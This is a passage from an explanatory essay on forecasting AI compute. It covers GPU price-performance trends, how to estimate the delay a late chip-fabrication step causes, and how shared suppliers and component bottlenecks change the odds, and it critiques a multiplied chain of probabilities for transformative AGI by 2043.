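| Specialised units | Tensor Cores since 2017 | Refinements, but no second switch from general to specialised circuits |
| Fewer 64-bit units | 64-bit speed has fallen since 2022 | Little left to remove |
| Larger dies | Close to the largest printable area | Almost none |
| More dies per package | Two in Blackwell | Yes, but each one adds silicon, power and packaging |
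| More power per GPU | From 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025 | Yes, with better cooling and higher bills |
| Better transistors | Denser and more efficient in each generation | Yes, if new fabrication steps arrive |

Del Sozzo and colleagues measure speed at a fixed number of bits, which removes only part of the problem. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. The arrival of 16-bit units and Tensor Cores then raised speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year. Without that gain, growth would have been roughly 43% a year instead of 62%.

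The improvements in the table that can continue longest need new transistors, more packaging or more power. A forecaster who extends the 62% trend without mentioning any fabrication step is therefore assuming either that fabrication will deliver more than it did in the past or that design will produce another big gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates, because so many of the improvements were short-term solutions.

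#### The next one-off gain

People could have made much the same argument in 2019. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) examined 4,031 processors and found that GPUs had become faster mainly because their clock frequency had tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. Larger dies and higher power had also helped, but power had stayed near 300 watts for years because air and water cooling could not handle more.

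AI developers moved to Tensor Cores and number formats with fewer bits, which a comparison of 32-bit and 64-bit speeds did not count. The power limit also rose. A cautious forecaster might have missed these changes and predicted a slowdown, because each of the sources of progress described above looked close to its limit. Sun and colleagues did suggest that GPU makers would join several dies in one package, which Nvidia did with Blackwell five years later. Epoch AI's 2022 GPU model also left out Tensor Cores, which is another reason not to treat the known sources of progress as a complete list.

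DRAM shows that chipmakers don't always find a new method in time to keep a trend going. Its makers had every reason to find a new way to raise density, but for a decade nobody found one that restored the old pace. GPUs also had the unusual advantage of being general-purpose chips when the AI boom began, so designers could gain a lot by specialising them for one kind of arithmetic. Designers can't repeat that gain, because they are no longer starting from a general-purpose chip.

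There may also be fewer companies left to find substitutes. SemiAnalysis describes how DRAM makers with high costs sold too little to pay for the next generation, fell further behind and went bankrupt, until only a few large ones remained. The most advanced logic chips depend on even fewer companies, and ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. When EUV was late, Intel, Samsung and TSMC each had a working process they could extend. A trend measured over decades includes years when many more companies were trying different approaches. But the three remaining DRAM makers are still pursuing different cell designs, and the AI boom gives them far more money for research than they had before. The trend studies don't have the data to determine which effect is stronger.

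SemiAnalysis estimated that one layout option in TSMC's 3 nm generation, called FinFlex 2-1, would fit about 56% more transistors into the same area at about 35% higher cost, or about 1.16 times as many transistors per dollar (1.56 ÷ 1.35). SemiAnalysis called this the weakest improvement of any major process in more than 50 years. This is one outside estimate for one layout option, made before most customers used the 3 nm generation. But if later processes follow the same pattern, new manufacturing steps could arrive on schedule and still improve price-performance only slightly.

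### Where a trend is enough

A trend works best for forecasting the overall performance per dollar of AI chips about three to ten years ahead. Many steps and design changes contribute over that period, buyers can switch between products, and the trend's typical error is larger than the effect of most single delays. The choice of trend then matters as much as any step. For 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI estimates growth of 30% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find 41%. Epoch AI's estimate is lower because it covers more kinds of chip and counts Tensor Cores separately. Over five years, the lower rate gives a gain of 3.7 times and the higher rate 5.5 times. A forecaster should use a rate for a fixed number of bits, and lower it if much of the past gain came from changes that can't be repeated.

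For the next two or three years, the individual manufacturing steps are better evidence than the long-run trend. Designers have already chosen the processes for chips due in that period, so a forecaster can check whether each process is in production and how much packaging and memory manufacturers can supply.

Nobody has planned most of the steps needed more than ten years from now, so forecasters have little to inspect. A trend is then the only source of numbers, but the hindcasts suggest that it will be too optimistic, and its range is very wide. For price-performance that grows 1.4 times a year, the typical error after 22 years is a factor of about 14. Forecasters looking to 2050 also have to state whether they expect chip production to keep growing, because the forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws could differ by more than that factor.

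Forecasts of narrower quantities must account for individual manufacturing steps at any horizon. At the rates in the Nvidia data, 16-bit speed grows 11-fold in five years but memory bandwidth grows only 2.8-fold, so peak speed is a poor guide to performance on workloads limited by memory bandwidth. The number of AI chips can depend on one packaging method or one generation of HBM, with no time to build a substitute. In a forecast for one company, rivals' output can't make up for a failed step. The worldwide trend can't be used in a forecast for China, because export controls have cut the country off from many of the substitutes that kept that trend going.

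## How can a forecaster measure what one late step would cost?

To measure the effect of a late fabrication step, a forecaster can calculate the forecast with and without the step, then convert the difference into a delay. The delay often depends more on how fast spending grows than on the step itself. For example, losing half of the expected improvement in chips sets back a five-year forecast by less than a year if spending is growing quickly, but sets back a twenty-year forecast by ten years if spending is flat.

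### The procedure

1. Write the forecast growth as a product of factors, such as spending and price-performance, and list the unproven steps behind each factor.
2. State how much each step contributes, as a multiple.
3. Assign probabilities to different delays, including the possibility that the step never arrives.
4. Name the substitute route, the share of the gain it would recover and the date by which it could do so.
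5. Recompute the forecast for each outcome.

Growth factors multiply, so the forecaster has to measure each contribution in logarithms:

step's share of the gain = log(step's factor) ÷ log(total factor)

If chips become four times as fast and one step doubles their speed, that step provides one of the two doublings, or half of the gain.

A forecaster can estimate the effect of one late step by separating a real chip's improvement into its sources. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for Nvidia's A100 and H100, dividing the improvement into transistor density, clock frequency and chip design. A forecaster can do a rough version with Nvidia's published specifications, which list the H100 as 3.17 times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic (989 trillion operations a second against 312 trillion).

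| Source | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors (54 billion to 80 billion) | 1.48 | 34% |
| Higher clock frequency (1.41 to 1.83 GHz) | 1.30 | 23% |
| Everything else, mainly design | 1.65 | 43% |

The extra transistors came from TSMC's denser process. The higher clock frequency came partly from better transistors and partly from a higher power limit. Without the new process, Nvidia would therefore have lost between 34% and 57% of the gain. A forecaster who can't narrow such a range should run the calculation at both ends.

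#### How late is too late?

A delay only matters if it is longer than the slack in the forecast:

slack = end of forecast − planned start of production − time to reach full output − time from wafer to shipped chip

Suppose a forecast covers five years and depends on a step due in volume production after three, and the factory then takes a year to reach full output. Epoch AI estimates that factories make logic dies about 16 weeks (0.3 years) before the finished chip ships. That leaves 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 years of slack, so if the step is more than about eight months late, it will not contribute fully by the end of the forecast. Even if the step has a 90% chance of arriving eventually, the chance that it arrives in time could be below 50%.

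The delay probabilities should depend on how developed the step is. The technologies that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list took about 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production, so if a step exists only as a laboratory device, nearly all of the probability should lie beyond a five-year forecast. That range is far too pessimistic for a process with measured yields on a pilot line, and the company's own date is a reasonable starting estimate there. The distribution should still be skewed toward delay, since a step can easily be three years late but is very unlikely to be three years early.

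#### What counts as a substitute?

A substitute has to be available in time and in sufficient quantity, and the forecaster has to measure its value in the units of the forecast. For example, using TSMC's N2P in place of A16 would only slightly lower a forecast of chip numbers, but it would considerably lower a forecast of computing capacity limited by electricity.

Sometimes the older technology was going to improve anyway, and the forecast already includes that improvement. A forecaster who also counts it as a substitute for the late step will underestimate the effect of the delay.

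### A five-year forecast with growing spending

As an example with invented numbers, suppose compute grows 100-fold in five years, or by a factor of 2.51 a year, and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

price-performance: 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times

spending: 100 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 19 times

One new step provides half of the price-performance gain in logarithms, which is a factor of √5.4 ≈ 2.3. If it fails and nothing replaces it, then

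compute after five years = 100 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 43 times

delay = log(2.3) ÷ log(2.51) ≈ 0.9 years

Losing 57% of the compute is equivalent to an eleven-month delay at this growth rate, because the forecast would have passed 43 times only that much earlier. Which measure matters depends on the reader. A data-centre planner who has promised a fixed amount of capacity on a fixed date is short by more than half, while someone estimating when AI developers can afford a certain training run has to move the date by less than a year.

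For comparison, if the step arrived on time but spending grew by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.8, compute would grow to about 56 times its starting level. A fairly small error in the spending forecast would therefore throw off the compute forecast nearly as much as losing half of all progress in chips.

#### Adding delays and a substitute

Suppose this is the step with eight months of slack. The forecaster gives it a 45% chance of arriving within the slack, a 45% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. If it misses the date, there is a 60% chance that a substitute recovers half of its contribution, again measured in logarithms (a factor of √2.3 ≈ 1.5).

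| Outcome after five years | Probability | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The step contributes fully | 45% | 100 times |
| It does not, but the substitute works | 55% × 60% = 33% | 66 times |
| Neither contributes | 55% × 40% = 22% | 43 times |

The median is 66 times and the average is about 76 times. The original forecast of 100 times is the most likely outcome, so someone could defend it as the "base case" even though compute falls short of it more often than not. Publishing all three rows takes little effort and lets readers use their own probabilities.

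The loss of compute after year five depends on whether other steps had to wait for the late one. If the step arrives in year seven and nothing else depended on it (as A14 does not depend on A16), compute returns to the original path once factories reach full output. But if each later process builds on the late one, they are all delayed too, and the loss continues through the end of the forecast.

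### A twenty-year forecast with flat spending

The second invented case has the same 1.4-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, but spending stays constant for twenty years. Compute then grows by 1.4²⁰ ≈ 840 times. Losing steps worth half of the gain in logarithms divides this by √840 ≈ 29, so

compute after twenty years = 840 ÷ 29 ≈ 29 times

delay = log(29) ÷ log(1.4) = 10 years

One formula covers both cases:

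delay = share lost × years × log(yearly price-performance growth) ÷ log(yearly compute growth)

The delay is about eleven times as long as in the five-year case, by a factor of four because the forecast is longer and a factor of 2.7 because spending doesn't grow. In the five-year case, price-performance supplies only 37% of the growth, measured in logarithms, so losing half of its gain causes a delay of 18% of the five years. With flat spending, price-performance supplies all of the growth, so losing half of its gain causes a delay of half the forecast period.

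"Ten years" means that compute in year 20 is where the forecast had put it in year 10. A buyer may wait longer than that for the forecast 840-fold increase. If price-performance returns to growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after year 20, the increase arrives ten years late. If it continues at the slower rate of the previous twenty years, a factor of about 1.18 a year, the increase arrives twenty years late. Forecasters should say which of these they mean. The difference hardly matters over five years with growing spending, because the two waits are then eleven and thirteen months.

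In a forecast this long, a single step might account for a twentieth of the gain, so losing it would set the forecast back one year. The ten-year figure better describes the delay from a long slowdown, such as the one in DRAM density, than the delay from one late machine.

### When several steps have to work

Suppose that a forecast needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of arriving in time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them do is

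0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If substitutes rescue half of the failures, each step's contribution has a 90% chance of arriving one way or another, and the chance for all five rises to

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Checking whether each step has a substitute can change a forecast more than refining the step's probability. Raising the estimate for one step from 80% to 90% increases the overall probability only from 33% to 37%.

The 33% is the chance that all five steps arrive, but missing one usually reduces computing power rather than eliminating it. If each step improves price-performance by a factor of 1.4, all five together improve it 5.4 times and any four improve it 3.8 times. With the same probabilities for each step, the chance that at least four arrive is 74%, so a forecaster can be 74% confident of at least 3.8 times but only 33% confident of the full 5.4 times.

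So the forecaster must decide whether each step is required or only helpful. A chip designed for a particular process needs that process, and a new wafer size needs every kind of machine to support it. For the world's total compute, most transistor improvements are helpful but not required.

#### When every chip needs every component

Every AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of them limits output. Suppose manufacturers can supply logic for 20 million chips, packaging for 11 million and memory for 10 million. A new logic process that fits twice as many dies on a wafer would add no chips. A new memory step that raises memory supply by 50% would raise chip output by only 10%, to 11 million, because packaging would then become the limit. If the memory step is late, output will be 1 million chips lower than it would have been on schedule.

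In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used nearly all the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 400,000 of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers that Epoch AI estimates for the year. A manufacturing step that increased only the supply of logic wafers would therefore have added few AI chips that year.

Taking the smallest of three best guesses overestimates output. Suppose each of the three supplies is independently equally likely to be enough for 8 million or 12 million chips. Each averages 10 million, but output reaches 12 million only if all three are high, a one-in-eight chance. Average output is therefore 8.5 million, 15% less than the best guesses imply. The shortfall disappears if all three supplies always rise and fall together.

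### Shared suppliers and shared causes

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent, but in chipmaking several steps often depend on one supplier, such as ASML or TSMC. A fire, an export ban or one faulty component could delay all those steps at once.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared supplier fails and stops all five steps. If it doesn't fail, the steps succeed or fail independently. Each step's overall chance of success, including the supplier risk, is still 80%.

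| | Independent | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps arrive | 33% | 50% |
| None of them arrives | 0.03% | 10% |
| At least one of two alternative routes works | 96% | 89% |

With a shared supplier, complete success is more likely because failures tend to happen together. But total failure is about 300 times as likely, and having two alternative routes helps less than it seems, since one event can stop both. The table's last row matters most in practice. For example, the substitute for High-NA EUV also runs on ASML's machines, so it is useful if High-NA has a technical problem but little help if ASML cannot deliver or service machines.

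Forecasts of delays need to account for events that can delay several steps at once. A simulation can do this by drawing the shared event first and then drawing each step's delay from a distribution that depends on it. Epoch AI's simulation of component use instead draws each uncertain quantity independently from a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Independent draws make sense for measurement errors, because a wrong guess about wafer prices does not make a guess about packaging yield wrong as well.

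Failures can also be linked in a forecast because the forecaster is unsure about conditions that affect every step. Suppose a forecaster thinks the industry is equally likely to be entering a good decade, in which each step has a 95% chance of arriving, or a bad one, in which each has a 65% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five arrive is 44%, rather than the 33% it would be if the steps were independent. After four steps have arrived, a good decade looks much more likely, so the forecaster should raise the chance for the fifth from 80% to 90%.

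### A chain of ten probabilities

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a forecasting contest held by Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of such steps. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten events that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

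| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
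| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Chipmaking strongly affects this result. The required running cost, which depends heavily on hardware, and the required growth in chip production have a joint probability of 0.16 × 0.46 ≈ 7%. If both were certain, the result would be 5.4% instead of 0.4%.

#### The objections

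Critics called this the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an outcome into so many stages that the product of their probabilities is tiny, whatever the outcome is. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the critics suggested two other possible sources of error.

Critics mainly objected that the list treats factors that can make up for each other as separate requirements. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cleverer AI can work with worse robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 when the answer is 1 in 2. Others pointed out that the list counts the ways a war could slow AI down but not the ways it could speed AI up.

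They also doubted that the probabilities were conditional enough. In a world that already has cheap AGI algorithms, investors would put a lot of money into chip factories, so a 46% probability of the growth in production seemed low to them. Such a world is hard to imagine in detail, and people who try tend to make it too much like the present.

#### The reply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection, and their paper defends the framework against the charge that it is a trick. They conditioned each event on the earlier ones, and Sanders said that the figure for chip production would otherwise have been far below 46%. He also said that they averaged over a wide range of possible computing requirements instead of assuming a fixed one, which allows better algorithms to make up for fewer chips. To check that the method does not always produce tiny numbers, they applied it to 2100 and got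 41%. Sanders asked the critics which alternatives were missing and what probabilities they would use instead.

That is a fair challenge, but averaging over requirements answers only part of the complaint about chips. The $25 limit is still a yes-or-no test, so a system that cost $30 an hour would count as a failure, partly because of the contest's definition. The asymmetry about wars also remains. But removing all five possible derailments would raise the answer to only about 1%, so the dispute is about the five events at the top of the table.

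Adding 20 percentage points to each of those five estimates raises the final answer almost ninefold, from 0.4% to 3.4%. Few people could say with confidence that a robot forecast should be 60% rather than 80%, so a long chain of estimates can look much more precise than the judgements that went into it.

Progress toward one of the events has been fast since 2023, when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used very roughly 20,000 wafers a year for AI chips. The four largest designers used about 400,000 in 2025. Comparing one company with four exaggerates the growth, and 400,000 wafers may still be far too few for what the paper had in mind. But a forecaster looking only for new steps could easily have missed most of the increase, because it came from making more chips on proven processes.

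#### When multiplying helps

Leaving out the multiplication is also risky. Studies of gamblers found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, according to a passage by Daniel Kahneman reproduced on the blog Farnam Street. People start from the chance of a single stage and adjust it too little. A reader who sees five steps at 80% each will probably feel that the plan is likely to work, so it is useful to show that the product is 33%.

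A long list of substitutes should make a reader as suspicious as a long list of obstacles, because overestimating each substitute's chance of working also inflates the chance that at least one will. If a forecaster names four substitutes and gives each a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 87%. If the true chance of each is 20%, it is only 59%. Veedrac's ten candidates for new memory were an example of this mistake.

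The best compromise for compute forecasts is to multiply probabilities only for required steps and add the logarithms of the gains from all the others. Three or four required steps are usually enough to describe a forecast for 2030. A list of ten probably includes some that can replace one another.

### Questions to put to a forecast

A reader can apply most of this without building a model, by asking:

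- How much of the growth comes from spending, and when does the forecaster expect spending to stop growing?
- Which unproven steps have to reach large AI chips before the end date, and how much does each contribute?
- How many months late can each of them be before the answer changes?
- What would manufacturers use instead, and does it come from the same supplier?
- Which component limits the number of chips?
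- What is the forecast if the most important step fails?

If the forecaster can't answer the last question, the reader can get a rough answer by removing half of the price-performance gain and applying the delay formula. If that changes the date by only a few months, the remaining questions about fabrication are not worth much time.

Some events should make a forecaster run the calculation again:

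| Event | What to change |
|---|---|
| Large AI processors made on TSMC's 2 nm process ship in volume | Treat gate-all-around transistors as proven for AI chips |
| A16 begins to bring in revenue | Count the time to full output from that quarter |
| A customer qualifies HBM with hybrid bonding | Shorten the expected delay |
| JEDEC allows taller memory stacks | Expect hybrid bonding later, but also a smaller loss without it |
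| A toolmaker stops developing its machine for a planned step | Raise the chance that the step never arrives |
| A chip designer moves a planned product back to an older process | Use the older process's performance for that product |
| The largest buyers stop increasing their budgets | Recalculate every delay at the lower growth rate |

The last event would change the results most, and it is unrelated to chipmaking. A new roadmap date should change them much less, unless it comes with a measured yield.
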